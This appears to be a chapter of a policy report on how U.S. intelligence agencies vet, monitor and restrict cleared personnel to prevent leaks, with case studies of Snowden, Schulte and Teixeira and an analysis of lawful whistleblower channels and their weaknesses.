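Our new analyst signs lifelong nondisclosure agreements before seeing anything classified. People with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information also agree to show the government anything they write about that work, including fiction, before publishing it, even decades after they leave.

The Supreme Court upheld an agreement of this kind in 1980 against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim that the book contained secrets, but Snepp still had to give up his earnings from it. A federal judge applied the same principle to Snowden's memoir in 2019.

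These agreements mainly restrain people who want to publish under their own names and keep the money. They do not help an agency predict who will leak, and a source who passes documents to a reporter does not submit them for review first. Prepublication review may still prevent a few leaks by giving former officials a lawful way to criticize their agencies in print, if the reviewers are reasonably quick and fair.

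### Continuous vetting

Until recently, agencies reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and people with Secret clearances about every ten. Continuous vetting has replaced these reinvestigations with automated checks of criminal, terrorism, financial, credit, foreign travel and other public records. DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. Cleared people still update their questionnaire every five years.

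DCSA uses an FBI service called Rap Back to learn of arrests. The FBI keeps a cleared person's fingerprints and notifies DCSA when that person's criminal record changes, so DCSA doesn't have to repeat the search. DCSA (2026) announced that it would extend the service to the wider contractor workforce from April 2026, starting with people whose fingerprints it already had.

DCSA had enrolled roughly four million clearance holders in continuous vetting by December 2024, its director told reporters (Defense One, *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says*). The total reached about 4.18 million in fiscal 2025, including some workers without clearances. About 948,000 contractor employees were enrolled by September 2026, a DCSA official said in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026).

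DCSA estimates that the system lets it learn of troubling behavior three years earlier than before in high-risk posts and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones. According to the Performance Accountability Council, for every 100 people enrolled, DCSA receives about 1.13 alerts per quarter that call for action and that neither the person nor anyone else had reported. With 4.18 million people enrolled, that is about 47,000 a quarter. DCSA's total, which includes alerts about matters it already knew of, has stayed below 180,000 a quarter since mid-2022. The Department of Homeland Security, which presumably counts alerts more broadly, handled more than 500,000 in one recent quarter and rated 92 percent of them low-risk.

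Serious alerts need further investigation, and the number awaiting it tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The backlog affects people who may have done nothing wrong. A security executive at the contractor MANTECH told a federal advisory committee that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs or programs, as Jamison reports. DCSA said it had trouble reaching some of the people concerned.

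Continuous vetting has the same base-rate problem as the polygraph. At the current pace, DCSA would receive roughly 470,000 to 940,000 new alerts for every known ethics-driven leaker, and there is no reason to expect that the leaker would trigger any of them. Deciding that a memo describes a crime does not cause an analyst to miss a loan payment or get arrested, so the analyst's records would not change. Agencies would be more likely to notice what the analyst did next on a classified network, which they monitor separately.

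### Who applies and who stays

Many of the people most likely to leak may never enter this process. Someone who thinks governments should not keep secrets is unlikely to apply to the NSA, and would probably be unhappy there. This self-selection could do more to keep leaks rare than all official screening, but there is little evidence for this.

The available evidence concerns reasons other than conscience for staying away. The Performance Accountability Council says that many otherwise qualified candidates have given up on government work because vetting is slow and burdensome. The National Research Council raised the possibility that fear of wrongly failing a polygraph discourages good applicants as well as the bad ones agencies hope to deter. Testing the role of conscience properly would take a survey of attitudes toward secrecy among people who applied for cleared work, people who considered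 it but did not apply, and people who left.

Such a survey might find that self-selection works partly in the other direction. Secret work also attracts idealists, who may be more upset than cynics when their agency does something they think is wrong. Snowden enlisted in the Army Reserve in 2004 and later said he had wanted to help free Iraqis from oppression.

People who develop objections after joining can also resign, which is much safer than leaking. In early 2003 three American diplomats, Brady Kiesling, John Brown and Ann Wright, quit over the coming invasion of Iraq and explained their reasons publicly. Most people who resign for reasons of conscience probably do so more quietly, so they don't appear in counts of leakers or whistleblowers.

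Leak rates calculated from known cases already include the effects of vetting and of self-selection, however strong it is, because they describe people who chose secret work, passed the screening and stayed. Lowering the rates again because a program screens its staff would count the screening twice. A program that recruited people in some other way could have a quite different rate.

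## How do agencies limit and watch what cleared people do?

Screening cannot identify someone who will decide to leak ten years after joining an agency, so agencies also limit what cleared people can see and copy, record much of what they do, and ask their colleagues to report anything worrying. Some of these controls make a leak less likely, and others limit how much gets out.

### How the controls work

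Dividing secrets into compartments reduces both the chance that a given secret leaks and the damage one leaker can do. Fewer people know each secret, so if everyone with access is equally likely to leak, a compartment with 100 members is about a tenth as likely to produce a leaker as one with 1,000. Anyone who does leak can reveal little about other compartments. The drawback is that people who could use the information may never see it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, agencies shared more widely because they thought secrecy had kept clues from the people who needed them. That wider sharing gave Manning, a junior analyst, access to diplomatic cables from around the world.

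Least privilege applies the same idea to computer accounts, giving each person only the access their job requires. It is hardest to apply to system administrators and other "privileged users", who keep the networks running and can often access far more than they have any reason to read. After the leak by Snowden, who had been a privileged user, the White House memorandum *Near-term Measures to Reduce the Risk of High-Impact Unauthorized Disclosures* (2014) told agency heads to keep the number of privileged users to a minimum and divide up their duties. The person who runs a database, for example, should not also manage encryption keys or transfer files to portable devices.

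A two-person rule prevents anyone from taking a sensitive step alone. The memorandum required a second person to review and approve most transfers from a classified network to removable media, such as memory sticks. It also told agencies not to let people work alone in particularly sensitive locations. Such a rule is probably better at stopping a lone thief than people who share a moral objection. If one person in 100,000 would help with a leak, and two people decide independently, the chance that both would help is one in 10 billion. But colleagues see the same things, so their decisions are not independent. For example, nearly a dozen officials talked to *The New York Times* about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping.

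Limits on removable media mainly reduce the size of a leak. Without a way to copy files, a leaker can pass on only what they remember, which may be enough to reveal that a program exists but is much harder for a reporter to verify than a document. To reduce the harm from each leaked document, the White House also asked for reports that leave out the most sensitive details unless readers need them, use code words for sources and partners, and avoid collecting many secrets in one place. Code words seem to help, judging by MacAskill's explanation of why so little of Snowden's archive was published.

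User activity monitoring means recording and analyzing what individuals do on an agency's networks. It can reveal unusual copying before the material reaches a newspaper, and it may deter people who know about it. *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse* tested this deterrent effect on 269 computer users at eight companies. Those who were more aware of their employer's security measures expected punishment to be more certain and more severe, and were less inclined to misuse its systems. But the survey measured intentions rather than acts, and ordinary office misuse is very different from leaking state secrets.

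Colleagues can notice things that computers do not record, such as a change of mood or an odd interest in someone else's work. Agencies therefore require cleared people to report worrying behavior. This control costs almost nothing to set up, but it depends on people being willing to report someone they work with every day.

### Executive Order 13587

Before 2011 each agency largely decided for itself how to combine these controls. In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in response to Manning's leak. The order requires every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to have an insider threat program, an organized effort to prevent, detect and respond to harm by people with authorized access. It covers contractors as well as government employees. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011)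 contains the order and the policy that followed.

A task force led by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote minimum standards, which the president issued in 2012 along with a national policy. Agencies had 180 days to set up a program under a senior official. Each program must:

- monitor what users do on classified networks;
- evaluate information from personnel security files;
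- train employees to recognize and report possible threats;
- bring information from across the agency together for analysis and response.

The last requirement is the main difference between an insider threat program and ordinary computer security. A personnel office may know about a reprimand, a security office about a broken rule, and network staff about a large download. None of these is alarming alone, but someone with all three might deserve a closer look.

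Because future leakers are so rare, someone who shows several warning signs can still be very unlikely to become one. Suppose an agency finds three independent warning signs, each five times as common among future leakers as among everyone else. Showing all three multiplies a person's odds of being a future leaker by 125. Using the higher estimate for a Top Secret career, that raises the chance from one in 160,000 to about one in 1,300. It makes sense to check such people discreetly, but treating them as suspects would wrong nearly all of them.

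The programs also have to look for spies and people who might become violent. They are not allowed to try to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. That restriction is hard to apply on a network that records everything, because the records will include an employee's preparations for a lawful complaint. The employee's protection then depends on how analysts use those records.

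Private AI developers may adopt the same model. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) includes the federal requirement for an insider threat program, with an incident team drawn from several disciplines.

The order did not stop Snowden, who copied his files between August 2012 and May 2013, while agencies were still setting up their programs. The 2014 memorandum therefore added measures and gave agencies until the end of that year to finish them within their existing budgets. It acknowledged that technical fixes alone could not fully deal with a determined insider.

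### What the NSA did after Snowden

The NSA began its own reforms in June 2013, the month of the first Snowden stories. It drew up 40 "Secure-the-Net" initiatives to tighten control of its computer systems and data and to increase oversight of its staff. The director wanted all of them finished by June 2015, and that month the agency told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

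Congress asked for an independent check. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven initiatives that the auditors considered especially important for security. They visited four sites and reached these conclusions:

| What the NSA promised | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| A new system of tiers for administrators' access | Done |
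| A count of system administrators, and removal of access that users did not need | Done |
| Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly done; some equipment was not secured |
| Two-stage authentication for system administration | Partly done; it did not cover all high-risk users |
| Technology to oversee what privileged users do | Not effectively done |
| Fewer privileged users | Not done; the number rose |
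| Fewer people authorized to move data on removable media | Not done; the number rose |

The number of privileged users matters most here, because Snowden's leak had shown how much one such person could take. The public version of the audit blacks out the figures, but it shows that the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had before the leak. The agency had tracked them by hand on a spreadsheet, which it no longer had when the auditors asked for it. From July to September 2013, it removed privileged access from only some users and made them apply to get it back. It recorded the reduction in privileged users as complete in July 2013, but could not show the auditors how many it had before or after. The number then rose steadily until May 2016, when the auditors' chart ends.

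The NSA also lacked a reliable count of the people authorized to move data on removable media, because its list of them had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In January 2014 the agency told everyone who wanted this authority to apply for it. Fewer people applied than the agency estimated had held the authority before, and it counted the difference as a reduction, though it admitted it could not support the estimate. Over the next 12 months the number of approved people kept growing.

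Security did not necessarily get worse when the number of privileged users grew. The NSA now had a list of these users, many had been through a fresh review, and its work may have required more administrators than before. The agency told the auditors that its layers of defense had significantly reduced the risk and that no plan could remove it. The Department of Defense Inspector General accepted that the risk could not be eliminated, but found that the NSA had no overall strategy and no sound way to measure whether an initiative had worked. A senior NSA technology official said the agency had been more concerned with acting than with assessing specific risks.

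That behavior is understandable in a crisis, but it makes the NSA's figure of 34 completed initiatives poor evidence of how well the agency was protected. The leaders of any secret program would have the same problem, because they too would learn about their controls mostly from the people responsible for them.

### Two later breaches

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2017) described considerable progress since the executive order. In March that year, the CIA learned from the WikiLeaks website that it had lost a large collection of its hacking tools. In 2023, an airman's posts about the war in Ukraine exposed different problems in the Air National Guard. Neither the man who leaked the CIA's tools nor the airman seems to have acted mainly from conscience.

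| | CIA hacking tools | Documents on the war in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Joshua Schulte, software developer | Jack Teixeira, computer technician |
| Motive | Revenge on colleagues, according to prosecutors | Apparently, to impress friends online |
| Volume | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | More than 40 images of classified information |
| Time to discovery | About a year | More than a year |
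| Warnings missed | Different offices held information but did not combine it | Colleagues saw him looking at intelligence he did not need |
| Main failure | No monitoring, and few compartments | Colleagues did not report what they knew |

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), the official account of the first breach, describes it as the largest data loss in the agency's history. Senator Ron Wyden obtained a redacted part of the report from the Justice Department after it was used as evidence in court, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. The report attributes the breach to an unnamed CIA employee. FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* (2020) links the breach to Schulte, whose first trial had just ended without a verdict on the main charges. A second jury convicted him in 2022.

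The tools were on a network that CIA developers used to write software. It had no user activity monitoring, although the agency's main office network did. Most of the sensitive tools were not in compartments, users shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on removable media. Because nobody had kept adequate records of what people did on the network, the task force could not determine how much was taken, and its highest estimate is almost 190 times its lowest.

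The network still met every CIA requirement in force at the time, five years after the executive order. The CIA task force attributed the slow spread of monitoring to resource choices and cultural resistance, and said the unit had put building tools ahead of protecting them. It added that the agency might still not have known about the theft if the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead of a website. This strongly supports the earlier point that nobody can count successful spies.

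The CIA also had warnings about a person who posed a risk, but did not recognize them or act on them in a coordinated way. Its medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence offices and its line managers did not always share what they knew. The 2012 standards were supposed to bring such information together.

The Air National Guard's failure was due more to people than to equipment. Teixeira maintained computer systems for the 102nd Intelligence Wing on Cape Cod and had access to far more intelligence than he needed for that work. Prosecutors said he began sharing classified information in early 2022, and The Washington Times (2023) reported that he shared more than 40 images. He pleaded guilty in 2024.

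The Air Force inspector general examined Teixeira's unit separately from the criminal case (U.S. Air Force, *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure*). According to Benjamin (2023), in *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks*, the two main contributing factors were unit members' intentional failure to report security concerns and a poor culture around classified information. The inspector general did not find that Teixeira's supervisors knew he was posting secrets. But some people in the unit knew of as many as four occasions when he had done something questionable, and a few who knew more held back details because they thought security officials might overreact. The inspector general believed that a full report from any of them could have ended the disclosures months earlier.

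The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and removed the wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley. It also reassigned the mission of the wing's intelligence group to other units, which were still carrying it out eight months later, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord* (2023). Colleagues of a future leaker like Teixeira now have more reason to fear the consequences of staying silent, though they may be just as worried about ruining someone's career over a misunderstanding.

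In both cases, as with Snowden, the government learned of the loss because the material became public. Snowden and Teixeira had each been taking material for most of a year or longer, which left plenty of time for monitoring or a colleague to stop them. All three men worked with computer systems rather than writing or using intelligence reports. People in such jobs can be a serious risk even if they have no part in a program's decisions, and a list of its key scientists or officials would leave them out.

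An agency looking only for signs of dissent would have missed both Schulte and Teixeira. Controls on access and copying work regardless of motive, so the steps an agency takes against thieves and spies also hinder people who want to expose wrongdoing. The leaders of a secret program could therefore be fairly well protected against a whistleblower even if they didn't expect one.

### Fair treatment as a control

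A harsh security program can weaken coworker reporting, one of its own controls, if people keep quiet about a colleague because they expect an overreaction. Some researchers argue that employers should rely more on treating staff well, which is called positive deterrence. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* contrasts this with "command and control", meaning rules, technical limits, monitoring and punishment. It argues that most insiders who do harm begin as loyal employees, and that some turn against their employer after it handles a stressful period badly. Employees who feel valued and fairly treated should be less likely to turn, and more willing to follow rules when nobody is checking.

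The main evidence comes from *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016), a study from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the Defense Department funds. The researchers began with three cases of disgruntled insiders who had deliberately done harm. They rated each insider from −2 to +2 on engagement with the job, relations with co-workers and belief that the organization supported them. Belief in the organization's support was negative in all three cases, engagement in two and relations with co-workers in only one. Because the researchers chose disgruntled insiders, it is not surprising that all three felt unsupported.

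The next study surveyed people who run insider threat programs. One person from each of 23 organizations estimated how supported and fairly treated its employees felt, and how often employees committed theft or sabotage by computer. On five-point scales, each additional point of perceived support was associated with 1.04 points less misbehavior (95 percent confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71), and each additional point of perceived fairness with 0.35 points less (0.12 to 0.78).

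These correlations are statistically significant, but the survey is weak evidence of cause and effect. Each respondent estimated both the treatment of employees and their misbehavior, and someone who dislikes their employer might give bad marks for both. Only 22 percent of respondents answered every question, so the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Misbehavior could also lead to worse treatment, if organizations respond to thefts with restrictions that make everyone feel mistrusted. Moore and colleagues said that the results could not be generalized to other organizations.

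They also built a computer model of an organization with about 1,000 employees, of whom roughly 150 are disgruntled at any time. Each year 0.2 percent of the disgruntled group attack the organization, which gives about six incidents in 20 years. If employees become dissatisfied half as fast and recover 50 percent faster, there are half as many incidents. The model shows what would follow from these assumptions, but it does not test them. It also leaves out employees who like the organization but object to one of its programs.

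A later survey of the same professional group found considerable worry that relying too much on control would damage employees' rights, trust and productivity, and drive away good staff. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* concludes that the evidence is convincing enough for organizations to adopt positive deterrence now. The recommendation is sensible because treating people fairly is worth doing anyway, but nobody has shown that it prevents leaks. A systematic review of the wider field, *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?* (Ruohonen and Saddiqa, 2024), found that the research still lacked robust psychological theory.

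Practitioners have nevertheless moved in this direction. ATARC's *Insider Risk 2025 Update* (2025), from a working group of government and industry specialists, favors helping employees early, partly because agencies can then keep people they would otherwise lose.

Support of this kind might help someone like Schulte, if prosecutors were right about his motive. It would probably do less for someone like Thomas Tamm, who thought the wiretapping program was illegal, because better treatment would not have changed whether it was legal. Fair treatment could still help if it persuaded people with moral objections that their superiors would listen.

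### Have the controls made leaks rarer?

The executive order applied to every agency with classified networks, so these reforms have no control group. Outsiders also can't see most of the successes, because an agency that stops a leak has little reason to announce it and good reason not to explain how. They can only compare the years before and after the reforms.

The end of 2014, the deadline for the White House measures, is a reasonable dividing line. Of the 14 known or alleged ethics-driven leakers since 1993, ten acted in the 12 years before that date and four in the 12 years after it. Among the undisputed cases, five came before and two after, so the number of leakers fell by more than half on either count.

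Chance could easily explain the drop. If the true rate had not changed, a drop at least as large as the one from ten to four would still happen about 9 percent of the time, and a drop at least as large as the one from five to two would happen about 23 percent of the time. The drop is also smaller if the count starts in 1993 instead of 2003. The list has nobody from 1993 to 2002, so including those years lowers the earlier period's average to about 0.45 leakers a year, compared with 0.33 afterward. Researchers would need about 70 known cases to reliably detect a halving of the rate. If cases appeared at the 2003 to 2014 pace and then at half that pace, collecting that many would take more than a century.

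The count of known leakers is also a flawed measure of success. Better monitoring makes it easier to identify leakers, so the number of known cases could rise even if the number of leaks fell. And some people who leaked in the past few years may not have been charged yet.

The size of leaks is more informative. Manning and Snowden took their enormous collections within about three years of each other, before agencies had finished the reforms. None of the four more recent people on the list is known to have disclosed nearly as much. Reality Winner leaked a single report. The largest known theft since then was Schulte's, from a network that lacked the most important controls. This is consistent with the controls limiting how much a person can take, but the recent leakers may never have wanted to take more.

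The best comparison comes from the CIA breach, in which one person apparently stole from a network with uneven protection. The developers kept the final versions of their tools in a folder named Gold, which was better protected than the rest of the network. WikiLeaks published material from less protected parts, including older versions of tools that were also in Gold. The CIA task force concluded, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the Gold folder, the most valuable part of the network. One reason it gave was the better protection, but another was that the folder held several terabytes and was harder to move. Even this comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the controls.

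## Do lawful reporting channels prevent leaks?

Limits on access and copying hinder someone who has already decided to leak. Lawful reporting channels could prevent that decision by giving a person with a moral objection someone other than a reporter to tell. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a history written for Congress, gives the usual reasoning. Employees who trust the channels will probably use them, while those who don't may stay silent or take classified information elsewhere.

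### Where a cleared person can take a concern

An NSA analyst who believes a secret program breaks the law can tell a supervisor or anyone higher in the chain of command, up to the head of the agency. The analyst can also go to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside the government. The NSA has its own inspector general, and another covers all 18 intelligence agencies.

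The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 added a route to Congress for an "urgent concern". This means a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about one, or a reprisal for reporting either. The procedure has four steps:

1. The analyst gives the complaint to an inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible and, if so, send it to the head of the agency.
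3. The head of the agency has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or misreports it, the analyst may go to the committees directly, after notifying the head of the agency and getting instructions on how to protect the classified material.

The process is weakest at the last step. The inspector general and the agency head have deadlines for passing a complaint on, but DeVine mentions no deadline for issuing the instructions, and the official who must issue them may be the one the complaint accuses. The law also bars courts from reviewing how an agency handles a complaint.

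The definition of an urgent concern excludes differences of opinion about public policy, so the lawful channel doesn't cover much of what leakers of conscience have objected to. Of the seven undisputed cases since 1993, only Thomas Tamm's stated reason was plainly that a program was illegal. Daniel Hale thought drone killings were wrong, whether or not government lawyers had approved them. Reality Winner thought officials were misleading the public, but the law covers false statements only if they are made to Congress. Shamai Leibowitz was worried about what Israel might do.

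### What the law protects

The 1998 Act has "protection" in its name but did not protect anyone from reprisal. Later measures filled the gap in stages, with contractors usually last:

| Year | Measure | What it added | Position of contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Whistleblower Protection Act for intelligence agencies | The route to Congress | Could use it |
| 2010 | Intelligence authorization act | A general ban on reprisals for complaints to the new intelligence community inspector general | Covered |
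| 2012 | Presidential Policy Directive 19 | A specific ban on reprisals affecting someone's job or clearance, with a review process | Not mentioned |
| 2014 | Intelligence authorization act | The same protections in statute, extended to disclosures to the intelligence committees | Not mentioned |
| 2018 | Surveillance reauthorization act | Protection of contractors' jobs and clearances | Covered |
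| 2022 | Intelligence authorization act | Sole power for inspectors general to decide what is an urgent concern | Covered |

Snowden, a contractor, said in 2013 that the official channels did not protect people in his position. He was largely right, because the specific protections introduced in 2012 left out contractors. An intelligence directive first issued in 2014 protected their security clearances, and Congress protected their jobs in 2018. A separate law lets service members talk to any member of Congress but sets no procedure for handling classified information.

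None of these measures covers disclosures to the press. *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, an official guide, warns that the 2012 directive does not protect disclosures to journalists or anyone else outside the government.

Even employees who complain lawfully have limited protection. An agency accused of retaliating can win by showing that it would probably have taken the same action anyway. If an inspector general finds a reprisal, the head of the agency must consider the recommended remedy but can refuse it. The employee can then ask for an outside panel, but the agency can decline to follow the panel too. ODNI's *Making Lawful Disclosures* confirms that contractors can also ask for a panel. People who lose their clearances in reprisal cannot sue under the 2014 law, and in a secret agency losing a clearance usually means losing the job.

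Anonymity is just as poorly protected. The law restricts when an inspector general may name a whistleblower, but DeVine notes that it does not apply to a journalist or member of Congress who learns the name. The Project On Government Oversight, an advocacy group, has asked Congress to ban exposing whistleblowers' identities and to let those who are exposed sue (POGO's *fact sheet strengthening protections for intelligence community whistleblowers*).

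### How often people complain, and how often they win

Federal inspectors general together receive hundreds of thousands of whistleblower complaints a year, according to *Undoing Accountability*, which Pasternak wrote for the advocacy group Public Citizen. That total covers the whole government, so it is weak evidence about intelligence agencies.

Kevin Poulsen reported in The Daily Beast in 2018 that a review had examined 190 claims of retaliation against whistleblowers at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had decided only one in the whistleblower's favor, after 742 days. Intelligence officials halted the review before it was finished.

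Some of the other claims were presumably weak, and many probably concerned waste or office quarrels. Still, 190 is more than 13 times the number of known or alleged leakers of conscience since 1993. Far more people, then, have reported a problem internally and felt punished for it than have gone to the press. If bad experiences with the channels usually turned people into leakers, there should be many more leakers.

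### Three complaints

Thomas Drake of the NSA tried official channels before he talked to a reporter. He and three colleagues thought the agency was wrong to reject ThinThread, an in-house surveillance system that they considered cheap and protective of Americans' privacy. The NSA chose Trailblazer, which contractors were developing for billions of dollars, according to *National Security* (2025) by the Government Accountability Project, a legal group that has represented all four. Drake's lawyer writes in Salon's *Tulsi Gabbard’s conflict of interest — and hypocrisy* (2026) that Drake was one of the first intelligence whistleblowers to use the 1998 Act.

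The colleagues complained to the Pentagon's inspector general in 2002, and Drake supplied evidence. The inspector general's report, finished in 2004, supported much of their complaint but was classified. Drake later contacted a reporter at *The Baltimore Sun*. In 2007 the FBI searched the homes of all four men, and in 2011 a judge sentenced Drake to a year's probation. So an inspector general can largely agree with a complaint and still not prevent a leak if the person who complained sees nothing change.

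The Ukraine complaint of August 2019 got much further. An intelligence officer alleged that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community inspector general, found it credible and urgent within the 14 days allowed. The acting director of national intelligence then had seven days to forward the complaint, but he consulted the White House and the Justice Department instead. The Justice Department advised that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the president is not a member of the intelligence community and the call was not an intelligence activity.

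Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, as the law requires when an inspector general and the director cannot settle a dispute. The committees received the complaint on September 25, 30 days after he had sent it to the director. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him. The channel did inform Congress, but only because the inspector general was willing to challenge his superiors. Congress later gave inspectors general the final say on whether a complaint is urgent.

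Atkinson and the whistleblower fared less well. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020. Six years later Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, asked the Justice Department to investigate their roles in the affair. She argued that Atkinson had relied on second-hand evidence and that officials had invented a story, but the documents she released contain no direct evidence of a crime, according to CBS News' *Gabbard sends criminal referrals to DOJ for whistleblower and watchdog*. Such referrals are rare (Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas, 2026, *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump's 2019 impeachment*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, predicted that this one would come to nothing but would discourage future whistleblowers, which he suspected was its purpose.

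The third complaint, which an intelligence employee filed on May 21, 2025, was about Gabbard herself. It alleged that a highly classified report had gone to too few people for political reasons and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. According to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*, the classified report concerned an intercepted call in which two foreigners discussed someone close to Trump. Analysts could not tell whether the callers were gossiping or deliberately spreading false information.

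Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, decided that the allegations would be urgent if true. In June she found the first allegation not credible and said she could not assess the second. The employee still had the right to go to Congress, but needed instructions from Gabbard's office. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that the inspector general's office asked for those instructions at least monthly. Congressional leaders first saw the complaint in early February 2026, more than eight months after the employee filed it.

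CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026) gives the official reasons for the delay, including a government shutdown, staff changes and "complexity in the classification". Gabbard's top lawyer could not read the complaint until December because he lacked the required clearance. The White House then reviewed it for executive privilege, a president's claimed right to withhold some communications from Congress. Gabbard said she had thought the matter was closed until December and had then acted immediately. In a tightly compartmented program, this kind of delay can happen without bad faith, because the people who handle a complaint must first get permission to read it.

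*The Wall Street Journal* revealed the complaint's existence at about the time Congress received it. Christopher Fox, by then the inspector general, said Gabbard gave her approval three days before the story ran, so publicity may not have forced the handover, although reporters usually ask for comment before they publish. The complaint was lawful and had spent months in a safe, but some of its contents leaked soon after the story, when anonymous sources described the intercepted call to several newspapers.

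Nobody has publicly settled whether the complaint was justified. Fox said he would probably not have called it urgent, and the Republican chairs of both committees supported Gabbard. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said officials had blacked out too much for him to judge. When the employee's lawyer offered to brief lawmakers, Gabbard's office warned that he and his client could face criminal charges if they revealed classified material (AP, *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress*, 2026). Gabbard left office in June 2026 after her husband fell ill (The Spokesman-Review, *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*). Democrats won both chambers of Congress that November (Curlee, *After Good Faith*, 2026), so they will soon control the committees and could reopen the matter.

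### Inspectors general since 2025

All these routes depend heavily on inspectors general, whose position has weakened. In January 2025 Trump fired 17 of them across the government, and the White House called them rogue and partisan. A federal judge ruled that September that he had obviously broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. She declined to reinstate the eight who had sued because he could lawfully fire them again, according to GovExec's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025).

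CREW, a watchdog group critical of Trump, reports in *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* (2026) that 55 percent of the 38 presidentially appointed inspector general posts were vacant at the end of 2025. Pasternak calculates that the staff of these offices shrank by about 12 percent between 2024 and 2026. The Pentagon's office, which oversees complaints from the NSA and three other intelligence agencies, shrank from 1,874 people to 1,616.

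The CIA and the wider intelligence community do have confirmed inspectors general. But Fox had been an adviser to Gabbard before the Senate confirmed him to oversee her office. His reading of the complaint against her may have been fair, and Johnson, a career official, had also doubted its main allegation. An employee deciding whether to report a powerful official would still notice the connection.

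### What people do when they see wrongdoing

People tend to overestimate their own willingness to report. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange tested this with 149 students in Amsterdam (*To Defy or Not to Defy*, 2012). An experimenter described a planned study of sensory deprivation and said that an earlier one had caused panic and hallucinations in participants. He asked each student to write a statement persuading friends to take part, without mentioning the dangers. He then left the student in a room with forms for reporting the study to an ethics committee.

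| | Wrote the statement | Refused | Reported the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What 138 other students predicted they would do | 4% | 32% | 65% |
| What the 149 students did | 77% | 14% | 9% |

Employees may have years to decide, while the students had only minutes. But cleared employees risk their careers by reporting, and the students risked almost nothing.

Surveys by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals against dismissal and other penalties, give some idea of how often federal employees face a choice about whether to report wrongdoing. In 2010, about 11 percent said they had recently seen wrongdoing, down from about 18 percent in 1992. In both years, about a third of those who were identified as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats.

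The 2010 figure allows a rough estimate of how often people leak once they have seen wrongdoing. If 11 percent of the 1.3 million people with Top Secret clearances witness wrongdoing in a given year, there are about 143,000 witnesses. The known cases work out to one leaker every two and a half to five years, or between 1.4 and 2.8 leakers per million witnesses per year. That is nine times the rate for the whole Top Secret workforce, but still very low. Most of the wrongdoing in such surveys is probably wasted money or favoritism, so the rate among people who have seen serious wrongdoing could be much higher.

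*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) gives more detail about the people who do come forward. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, and spent 90 to 180 minutes researching each. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, with intelligence the most common at six cases.

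At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers (87 percent) had a moral motive. Many had other motives too, and at least a third also held a grudge. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 percent, a range that reflects unclear evidence in some cases. Only four (13 percent) sought anonymity, three of whom were Tamm, Chelsea Manning and Winner. Cleared leakers may have more reason to hide than people who expose a fraudulent company, but four cases are too few to establish that.

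In Beri and Baker's sample of whistleblowers, half first reported to someone outside their organization, and at least 83 percent had gone outside by their last report. In at least 40 percent of cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on a report. These figures suggest that people leak after internal channels fail them, but the sample exaggerates the pattern, because someone whose supervisor fixes the problem has no reason to go further and won't appear on a list of famous whistleblowers. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they selected well-known cases in which the reports got through, so their figures are a poor guide to everyone who complains.

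"Outside" also includes lawful recipients. In October 2026 Jill Fields, a former FBI intelligence supervisor, told two senators that officials had ordered investigations of people merely for protesting against immigration raids. According to a letter from her lawyers at the Government Accountability Project (2026) and a co-counsel, she had raised this internally and suffered reprisals that drove her out of the bureau. If her account is right, she went to Congress because the internal channel had failed.

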